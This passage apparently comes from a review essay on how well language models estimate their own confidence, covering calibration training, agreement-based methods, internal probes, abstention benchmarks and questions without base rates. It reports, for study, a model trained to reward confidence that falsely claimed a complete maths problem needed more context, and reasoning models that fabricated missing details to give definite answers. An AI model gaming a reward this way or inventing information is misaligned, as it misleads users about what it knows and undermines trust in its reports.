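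A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". This verbalized confidence can in principle draw on anything in the model's reasoning, so the model could lower its number because there were no earlier lunar authorities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the number depends on how the user phrases the request. They also cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

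The third source is agreement, measured by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If the model has little relevant information, its answers should vary. But a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it, and a model asked ten times whether the lunar authority will survive may answer yes every time because that is the conventional opinion.

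Early results were mixed. According to *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that correcting a network's confidence after training works poorly when the data shift. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results as encouraging. The predictions remained accurate on new kinds of questions, especially for larger models, and confidence tended to rise when the prompt included a relevant hint.

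### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence before reasoning about a problem and again after answering it. During training, each model attempted every problem several times. The target for the first number was the share of attempts that succeeded, so if a model solved a problem in three of eight attempts, the target was 37.5% on all eight. The target for the second number was 100% if that attempt succeeded and 0% if it failed. The model lost reward in proportion to the squared distance between each number and its target, as with the Brier score.

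The training set had 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers tested the second number on new mathematics problems and on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

| Test set | Model | Right answers after training | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
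| Mathematics | 30B | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved on every set, so the models learned something that carries over from mathematics to other subjects. The larger model also became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on all four sets. On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence fell to a more suitable level but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

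After training, the smaller model still scored worse than a constant forecast would have. Its Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, while putting 38% on every answer would have scored 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.236, which is slightly better. On SimpleQA the model scored 0.163, while a constant 5% would have scored 0.048. Its calibration error on SimpleQA suggests that its average confidence was still roughly 35%, down from about 77% before training. That is a large improvement, but someone relying on the model's confidence would still expect about seven times as many right answers as it gives. The constant forecasts do have an unfair advantage, because choosing the right constant requires marking some of the answers first.

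When Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, calibration error rose on all three new subjects for both models. For the larger model on GPQA, it rose from 0.025 to 0.143. They suggest that training on the first number teaches the model to judge a question by its subject, format and difficulty before committing to an answer, but they haven't tested this explanation directly. If they are right, predicting the first number is closer than predicting the second to recognizing what kind of situation one is in.

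Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to state their confidence only before answering. Their method, CoCA, was also trained on mathematics problems, and was tested on mathematics, programming and factual questions. They compared it with a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state, and with an outside assessor, a second language model that is given only the question and predicts whether the first model will answer it correctly. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model.

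| Source of confidence | Mathematics | Programming | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence, without special training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| How predictable the model finds the question's wording | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Probe trained on mathematics | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Outside assessor trained on mathematics | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The probe and the assessor did very well on mathematics but hardly better than the untrained model elsewhere. They had presumably learned what a hard mathematics problem looks like, which helps little with a question about history. CoCA did worse than both on mathematics but did about as well in the new subjects as it had on mathematics. This stability depends on the model, though, and for the 3-billion-parameter version, CoCA's AUROC fell from 0.88 on mathematics to 0.67 on programming and 0.73 on facts.

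The wording measure scored 0.32 on the mathematics answers, which means it ranked them backwards. The model was more often wrong on problems whose wording it could easily predict, so familiar language is a poor sign that a model can answer a question.

Li and colleagues also found that training can produce false claims of ignorance. They first trained a model for accuracy and then rewarded it only for accurate confidence. Asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context, although the problem is complete and the answer is −2. The stated confidence was still accurate, because a reply like that is almost never correct. A grader who looked only for admissions of ignorance would have given the model full marks. CoCA avoids this by training for accuracy and confidence together and applying each reward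 only to the part of the reply it concerns.

### Learning from agreement

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need marked answers, which are often scarce in a new subject. The researchers sample two answers to each question and record only whether they match. They then train a small predictor to estimate the chance of a match from the model's internal state at the end of the first answer, and use a second batch of pairs to correct the predictor's estimates.

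One matching pair of answers is weak evidence about a single question. But if 140 of 200 questions with similar predictor scores produced matching pairs, the agreement rate for such questions is about 70%. An answer to a new question with a similar score then gets 70% confidence, and the model has to answer that question only once.

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on nine reasoning models under several kinds of distribution shift. They fitted it on some languages of a multilingual mathematics set and tested it on others, then did the same across two mathematics sets and across three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The method's average calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.175 for token probabilities and 0.236 for verbalized confidence. The method's error was lowest across languages (0.076) and highest between the question-answering sets (0.157). Sampling 100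 answers to every new question reduced the average error to 0.074, but takes far more computation.

Their mathematics also shows where the method can break down. At any level of confidence,

error against correctness ≤ error against agreement + gap between agreement and correctness

Collecting more pairs of answers shrinks the first term on the right, provided that the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. It doesn't change the second term. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, even a perfect estimate of how often the model repeats it will give that answer 90% confidence. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

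### Specialist medical questions

Confidence is most useful for deciding when a system needs help. In one common design, a model answers medical questions from memory when it is confident and looks up documents when it isn't. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested this design with Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two answers.

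| Questions | Right from memory | Right when always looking up | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

On the first two sets, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but looking things up made little difference. On the specialist questions, where looking things up helped most, confidence was almost useless. Other measures, tested on 200 of these questions, weren't clearly useful either. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.391, and agreement between repeated answers had 0.522, because the model often repeated the same mistake. Only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so the 0.391 isn't firm evidence that high confidence goes with wrong answers.

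Part of the failure comes from the test itself. Each specialist question has ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right, and the model got only 14.8%. Suppose the model either works out the answer or guesses at random. It would then work out about 5% of the answers and guess nearly 10% correctly, so almost two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No measure of confidence can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a perfect measure would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68.

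Lucky guesses don't explain the results for larger models. Five of these models stated their confidence on 200 questions from each set. Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, and probably few of those answers were lucky guesses, yet its AUROC was only 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% right and had an AUROC of 0.408. The comparison with easier questions is less certain. DeepSeek's AUROC on the licensing exam was also poor, at 0.542, but it got only eight of those 200 questions wrong, too few to measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The results show that a model can be much more accurate on specialist questions without being much better at identifying its mistakes.

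### Why recalibration cannot restore a ranking

The usual remedy for an overconfident model is to rescale its confidence. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75% and 80% into 67%. The probabilities fall but stay in the same order, so if high confidence was as likely for wrong answers as for right ones before the correction, it still will be afterwards.

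An invented example shows how this affects selective prediction. A model answers 100 exam questions and 100 specialist questions. In each set, its stated confidence is 90% on 50 questions and 50% on the other 50. On the exam, it gets 45 of the high-confidence questions and 25 of the low-confidence ones right. On the specialist questions, it gets 10 right in each group of 50. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, so by Chow's rule the model should answer when its confidence is above 80%.

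| | Exam questions | Specialist questions | Specialist questions after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% or 50% | 90% or 50% | 20% on all |
| Questions answered | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong answers given | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Cost of errors and abstentions | 5 + 10 = 15 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

Abstaining raises the accuracy of the answers given from 70% to 90% on the exam, but leaves it at 20% on the specialist questions, the same as if the model had answered them all. Recalibration helps by making the model abstain on every specialist question, which cuts the penalty from 50 to 20, but it can't identify the 20 questions the model would get right. A measure that could identify them would cut the penalty to 16.

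The correction in the last column also depends on marked specialist answers. A correction fitted on the exam would change nothing, because the model's confidence there is already right. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't carry over to another. When Zollo and colleagues used matching answers from one mathematics set to correct token probabilities on another, the average calibration error rose from 0.101 to 0.140.

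She and her colleagues tried five corrections on the specialist questions, some more elaborate than rescaling. The best raised AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. Reversing the ranking gave 0.494, as expected when the order is close to random. One correction used a classifier that compares questions with those from the licensing exam, so that the system could rely more on its confidence when a question was similar to the exam's. The classifier distinguished the specialist questions from the exam questions, but it rated them all about equally different, so it couldn't identify the ones the model would get wrong.

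That was still enough to choose a sensible policy. A system that detects that a whole batch of questions is foreign can look up documents for all of them, and in this study no confidence threshold did better than always looking things up. For the lunar authority, the equivalent would be a model that stops relying on its percentage even though it can't estimate how far off the percentage is.

### Signals inside the model

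A model's internal state might contain information about its uncertainty that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers look for this information with probes, often linear ones, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network and turn it into a probability.

Ahdritz and colleagues used linear probes to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty at each token. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so uncertainty about it reflects missing knowledge and is epistemic. The text "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, so uncertainty would remain even with complete knowledge. Labelling millions of tokens this way by hand is impractical, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was uncertain, they labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident and aleatoric if the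 large model was also uncertain.

Probes on LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia articles written after its training. Without further training, the same probes scored 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and a question-and-answer site. LLaMA 7B's own uncertainty scored 0.54 on the Wikipedia articles, so the probes were detecting more than that uncertainty. But the test left out intermediate cases, and including them in one experiment lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%.

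The labels are a bigger problem for recognizing Knightian uncertainty. If neither model can predict whether the lunar authority will survive, the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric, as it would for a coin toss. If the larger model confidently repeats a conventional opinion, the method labels the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic, as if the answer were known. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their "aleatoric" label includes uncertainty caused by gaps in the larger model's knowledge.

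Another method needs no larger model at the time of use. It shows the small model one of its own candidate continuations as if it came from another document, then asks for the continuation again. The model should adopt the suggestion if it lacks knowledge, but remain unsure if many continuations are acceptable. This comes close to Keynes's idea of weight, since it measures how far a small piece of evidence moves a probability. Its AUROC was about 0.7 on LLaMA 7B but close to chance on the Pythia models.

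Li and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal state into separate features, to determine whether a model recognizes a given person or thing. Such a feature might flag the name of a newly founded lunar authority as unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar name, like any unfamiliar input, can still belong to a reference class with good records.

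### Do the internal signals carry over?

The most direct evidence on selective prediction comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They measured how much the remaining answers improve as the least confident ones are discarded. A probe scores 1 if it does as well as someone who knows which answers are bad, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random.

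For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training data were narrower or came from different tasks. The plain probability of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on the same questions. A user who chose the probe for its higher same-dataset score would therefore have got worse results than the plain probability in all the other training conditions. A probe on the last layer scored 0.54 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but −0.12 after training on a single other question-answering dataset, which is worse than discarding answers at random.

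The plain probability doesn't work in general either. On long answers, it scored −0.01, and the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Results for both lengths were somewhat better when a language model, rather than an automatic measure of factual consistency, judged the answers.

Stacey and colleagues found that new probes trained on the new data worked well, so the model's internal state still held information about which answers were right. The old probe decoded that information incorrectly, and correcting the probe requires answers from the new subject that have been marked right or wrong.

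How much a probe's performance drops depends on what changes in the questions. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an internet post. They trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A change of medical specialty lowered AUROC by only 0.03, so testing on new specialties alone would have made the probes seem very robust. A change of writing style lowered it by about 0.10, and moving to two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. All of these questions were about medicine, so the probes had probably learned partly how one exam's writers write questions and wrong answers.

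One proposed remedy is to find the part of a model's internal state that controls its answer. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two models to judge whether their own programs were correct. They copied part of the internal state from one judgment into another and searched for the part that changed the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on that part beat the model's output confidence by 0.09 in AUROC when the programming language changed. The advantage wasn't consistent for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, or when they switched between two collections of programming problems. When they switched collections, none of the methods they tested reliably predicted whether a model's verdict was right.

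Campos and colleagues had more success predicting whether the programs were correct, largely because the probes detected problems on which the model tends to fail. The probes were much worse at distinguishing good programs from bad ones for the same problem. Detecting difficult problems helps in deciding when to run tests, but a difficult problem can still belong to a large class with a known failure rate.

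Other signals have remained useful under more limited changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. Across six models, a fixed probe beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.100 when the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interference changed. The probe may have kept working because the task stayed the same. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that internal representations are more spread out for groups of questions that a model mostly gets right, on three datasets unlike the original ones. In one test, the average spread for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.076 for groups with 30% of answers right to 0.089 for groups with all answers right. This could help someone judge a whole batch of questions, but such small differences are unlikely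 to be much help in judging a single one.

### Both sides of the test have known answers

Some of these methods don't need marked answers from the new subject during training. Zollo and colleagues' method needs only pairs of answers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that is trained on easy questions, using a copy of the model altered to make it unsure, and then applied to the original model on hard questions. But calculating a calibration error or an AUROC for the new subject still requires marked answers from it, and once those exist, the new subject is itself a reference class that can be used for calibration.

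These experiments therefore measure how well confidence carries over from one reference class to another. GPQA was new to a model that had learned to state its confidence on mathematics, but its questions had known answers, and anyone who had marked a few hundred of the smaller model's attempts could have told users to expect about 38% to be right. Nobody can measure such a rate for predictions about the lunar authority. Even if a model had a perfect AUROC on both mathematics and medicine, its 35% on a half-forgotten date would look the same to users as its 35% on the authority's survival.

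One could treat the test sets as a reference class, like the forecaster's 400 marked questions, and measure how often a model's confidence stays well calibrated on a new subject. CALIBER's larger model had a calibration error below 0.1 on one of three new subjects, but three subjects are far too few to give a rate. Even several hundred would give a rate only for questions that people can already answer.

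## Experiments with questions that cannot be answered

Other experiments use questions that nobody can answer and give a model credit for declining to answer. These questions resemble the lunar authority case more than questions about obscure facts do. But most of the reasons a question can be unanswerable have nothing to do with reference classes.

### Six reasons to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, grouped by the reason a model should abstain. Abstaining can mean saying "I don't know" or pointing out what is wrong with the question. The dog example in the table comes from the paper, and the other examples are invented.

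| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What will be the most widely spoken language in the year 3000? |
| False premise | Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize? |
| Stale information | Who won the latest election in France? |
| Subjective | Is Rome more beautiful than Paris? |
| Missing context | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? |
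| Unclear intent | How long does it take to get to Cambridge? |

A language model labeled each reply as abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set called Known Unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Models generally did much better when the answer was unknown than when they had another reason to abstain.

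The "answer unknown" questions are the closest to the question about the lunar authority, because more detail would not make them answerable. The good scores on them are weak evidence, though, because many of them sound unanswerable. Anyone can tell from the wording of a question about the year 3000 that nobody knows the answer, whereas "Will the authority fail in its first year?" has the same form as thousands of forecasting questions with good base rates. The stale questions resemble a structural break, because the model has plenty of information that used to be right. On one set of stale questions, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less.

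Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with versions that hadn't been trained to reason and found that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question, then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on ordinary problems but generally reduced abstention further. Model size had almost no effect on abstention, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

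GPT-4o, o1 and the other models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have trouble. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) cites AgentAbstain, a test from this year with 263 pairs of tasks. An agent should act on one task in each pair and hold back on the other. The best of 17 frontier models reached a paired accuracy of only 59.5%.

### Why guessing pays

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual ways of training and grading models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. They proposed stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is then

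p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and −0.2 points for one that is 70% sure. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − t, so it also doesn't account for doubt about p itself.

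Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, put a similar trade-off into training. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned c points and a wrong answer earned nothing, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was above c. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed with this reward. In one run, the model learned to abstain on every training problem and got stuck there, because a model that always abstains produces no right answers for the training to reinforce. The researchers therefore maximized a different quantity:

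(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(not wrong)

As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the training keeps pushing the model back toward solving problems.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using several values of c, and included a sentence in each prompt specifying how cautious the model should be. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, it answered about 27% of them at the most cautious and got two thirds of those right.

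Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the F1 score rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a standard model. But F1 combines recall with precision, so a program that always abstains would score 0.667 on a dataset where half the questions are unanswerable. Three of the AbstentionBench datasets have this split, because Kirichenko and colleagues made them by copying ordinary problems and deleting the context from the copies. Part of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution on every question.

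The method also helped when a model had to make a series of decisions. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a model trained with c = 0.5 cleared 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%. A model trained only to win cleared 67.4% and hit a mine on 17.0%. It made most of its errors late in the game, when winning had become unlikely and a safe move earned no reward.

In all these tasks, a program could check the outcome and reward the model thousands of times. Nobody can do that with the lunar authority's first year, so any caution the model shows about it would have to carry over from tasks with known outcomes.

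### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A model can also register a problem as unsolvable and answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked information needed to solve them. One problem asked for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining ⊗. The researchers instructed the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they either made up the missing details or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit.

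The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal states to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time. A monitor that checked for this signal and encouraged the model to abstain raised the abstention rate to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three points.

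Liu and colleagues conclude that the models err knowingly. But the probes may have detected signs of difficulty, such as repeated restarts, instead of a judgment that the problem had no solution. Interrupting the models gives somewhat better evidence. When the researchers stopped models that were repeating the same reasoning and asked for an answer, they could get a correct "I don't know" on more than half of the problems. The models could also often explain what was missing, although the researchers had already told them that the problem was unanswerable when asking for the explanation.

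These problems have a gap in the text that a careful reader can find. The question about the lunar authority is complete as written, but it lacks a set of past cases, and a model can't discover that by checking whether the question makes sense.

### Market questions with and without data

Aggarwal tested 12 frontier models on questions about the future. The main set had 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. All the dates fell after the models' training, and the price rose in half of the cases. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline by telling the client that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any choice to answer as a commitment. Some prompts included a panel of indicators, which are figures that traders compute from past prices and volumes.

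| What the model saw besides the question | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for something other than the share in question | 3.5% |

The models could read the panels. Three further sets of questions included some whose answers were in the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of these 864 questions and answered 99.9% of them correctly.

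Aggarwal then replaced the numbers in the panels. In this experiment, 12 models saw 24 market events with four kinds of panel.

| Panel | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Price, recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number taken from another date | 36.8% |

Aggarwal sometimes calls the first row "no panel", but it already contains some data. The invented panels worked as well as the real ones, which the design made almost inevitable. The false numbers were real ones for the same asset from another date, arranged so that a reader couldn't detect the swap. Any system that sees only the panel has to treat the two alike, just as no detector could distinguish the old government from the new one from company accounts. Aggarwal takes the result to mean that models respond to how authoritative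 the data look and not to the information in them.

The stronger evidence is that adding indicators raised commitment at all. When seven models answered questions about cryptocurrency prices, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. An extra indicator computed from past prices does little to help predict whether the price will rise, yet the models gave odds much more often when they had more indicators.

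The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the experiment with invented panels, three Claude models produced most of the effect. Four models never committed (one of them mostly gave unreadable replies), and three nearly always did. Claude Sonnet 5's commitment rate rose from 4.2% with the smallest panel to 62.5% with the full real one. A single model's rate also depended heavily on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the full real panels in this experiment but on none in a further test on cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% in the first experiment and 86.1% in the further test.

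In another version of the share-price test, the models first had to classify how knowable the question was. With the full panel, they labelled it irreducible 90% of the time. Across the full-panel and bare questions together, they committed to an answer after giving that label in only 4 of 910 cases (0.4%). Telling the models to classify the question first reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

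Aggarwal concludes that the models have the necessary judgment but don't use it when they choose an action. This may be right, and it suggests an easy remedy. But the label and the option to decline mean nearly the same thing, so a model that has just written the label has little left to decide. The 0.4% therefore shows only that models act consistently with a label once they have given it. They may not make the judgment unless asked.

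### Were the commitments mistakes?

These share-price questions have an excellent reference class. There are thousands of past ten-day periods, and prices rose in roughly half of them. The uncertainty is aleatoric, as with a coin toss. A model that answers 50% has therefore given the right odds, but Aggarwal's main measure counts that answer as a failure.

A stricter measure counts a decision as a commitment only if its probability is at least 15 points away from 50%. With the full panel, 7.5% of decisions were commitments on this measure, compared with 54.0% on the main measure. Roughly six in seven of the original commitments were therefore within 15 points of 50%. The average distance from 50% was 4.7 points for the bare question and 7.7 points with the full panel.

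The small departures from 50% made the models' scores worse. With the full panel, the answers had a Brier score of 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%, and an AUROC of 0.346. When models gave a price a 55% to 65% chance of rising, it rose only 35% of the time. But if the outcomes had been fair coin tosses, answers 7.7 points from 50% would have had an expected Brier score of about 0.256. If an AUROC of 0.346 were reliable, a trader could profit by betting against the models. If short-term prices are as unpredictable as the study assumes, much of the poor score must be bad luck. The models tended to follow recent trends and usually agreed with each other, so a short period in which trends reversed could have made most of them wrong.

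The weather questions have a similar problem. Their panels included a probability of rain from real forecasting systems, which have some skill ten days ahead. A model that read 24% and answered 24% probably gave sensible odds, but the main measure counted it as a failure. Aggarwal acknowledges this and treats the weather results as only suggestive.

The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can make a model more likely to give odds, but not that the model failed to recognize a situation without odds. One could test for that failure by asking a model about the lunar authority with and without an impressive panel of budget figures.

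### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions. Most of its 540 invented training cases were about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases came with a detailed but useless panel, and Aggarwal paired these with cases in which the panel settled the question. After training, the model committed to an answer in none of the 40 share-price cases, whatever the panel. But when given two prices, it usually chose a pointless web search instead of declining.

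The model might have learned only to refuse questions about the future. To check, Aggarwal tested it on answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. It usually answered the questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. It declined every question about the present, such as whether a die that someone had rolled and covered showed a six.

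The training was much less reliable when the reply format left no room for reasoning. In that format, some versions of the model stopped declining to answer and mostly called for web searches that couldn't help. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. One version, trained without the 24 sports cases, gave a probability on all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions, and those probabilities were on average 18.5 points away from 50%. Aggarwal suspects that the lack of room for reasoning caused the drop in reliability but can't fully rule out other causes, because the questions sometimes changed along with the format.

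Declining was probably also the wrong lesson. A good forecaster would say that the covered die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a six, though declining makes sense if the user wants a definite yes or no. A model that learns to decline questions about dice and coins is learning to treat risk as Knightian uncertainty.

### Questions built to have no odds

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) wrote 79 questions intended to be Knightian. The collection, FEH-79, contains forecasts of one-off events, questions about invented things, moral dilemmas, and strategic choices against unknown opponents. Each question was meant to have no defensible base rate and to be rare or absent in training data.

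Bogdan screened 36 multiple-choice items by putting them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. All four models answered "cannot be determined" on 6 items. On 5 others, all four gave the same definite answer, and Bogdan replaced those items because the models seemed to have a strong shared tendency toward that answer. The other 25 passed because the models' answers differed. In a second round, Bogdan collected five answers per model to each question and replaced three more items.

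Six in 36 is a low rate of shared recognition for questions that were meant to have no odds. The screening also removed some of the most useful cases. One draft question asked which class of assets would be the first to lose more than half its value, and 94% of the answers were commercial real estate. Bogdan dropped it because the models were repeating a popular story from the financial press. But a confident answer based on conventional opinion is exactly the failure to look for on Keynes's account. Disagreement between models is also a poor sign of Knightian uncertainty, since models can disagree about any hard question.

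The main experiment tested whether longer reasoning makes models less likely to recognize that a question has no answer. Seven models answered 31 Knightian items and 14 control questions five times under each of five instructions. Each Knightian item included the option "cannot be determined", which Bogdan scored as correct.

| Instruction | Knightian items scored correct |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
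| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about 7 steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no set length | 62.1% |

Accuracy was on average 12.7 percentage points lower when the language models reasoned than when they answered directly. In a statistical model that allows for differences between items and between language models, the estimated drop is 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on the control questions, which were about arithmetic and known odds.

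In three Qwen2.5 models, reasoning clearly did more harm on Knightian items than on controls. The difference was in the same direction for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but too small to rule out chance, and it reversed in Phi-3.5, the smallest model. When Bogdan ran a check that let the effect of reasoning vary from item to item, the probability that reasoning does more harm on Knightian items than on controls fell to 93.5%, just below the study's preset standard of 95%.

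### What accuracy means without a true answer

Of the 31 Knightian items, 20 are forecasts, and events will eventually show which answer was right. One example is whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. Physicists have recognized four such forces for decades, so "no" is probably right. A model that changes its answer from "cannot be determined" to "no" after thinking has arguably improved, but this scoring counts the change as an error.

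Even an invented subject can leave a question with an answer. Another example defines a "fnobel of order n" as a sequence in which each term satisfies

aₖ₊₁ ≤ aₖ × (1 + 1/k)

It then asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is a fnobel of order 1. The terms pass the test, since 3/2 is less than 1 × 2, 5/3 is less than 3/2 × 3/2, 7/4 is less than 5/3 × 4/3, and so on. "Yes" is at least as defensible as "cannot be determined", although the definition never explains what the order means.

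In other cases, the shift looks more like a real loss. In a small pilot, Mistral 7B was asked which two powers would sign the first binding treaty on AI safety. Answering directly, it chose "cannot be determined" two times out of three. When told to reason in about seven steps or more, it gave a definite answer to the same question every time.

A program that always chose "cannot be determined" would get all 31 Knightian items right. The control questions wouldn't reveal this, because they ask for numbers and apparently don't offer that option. Part of the 77.1% score for direct answers may therefore reflect a habit of picking the cautious option, and reasoning may weaken that habit. Aggarwal guarded against this problem by pairing the unpredictable questions with answerable ones in the same format.

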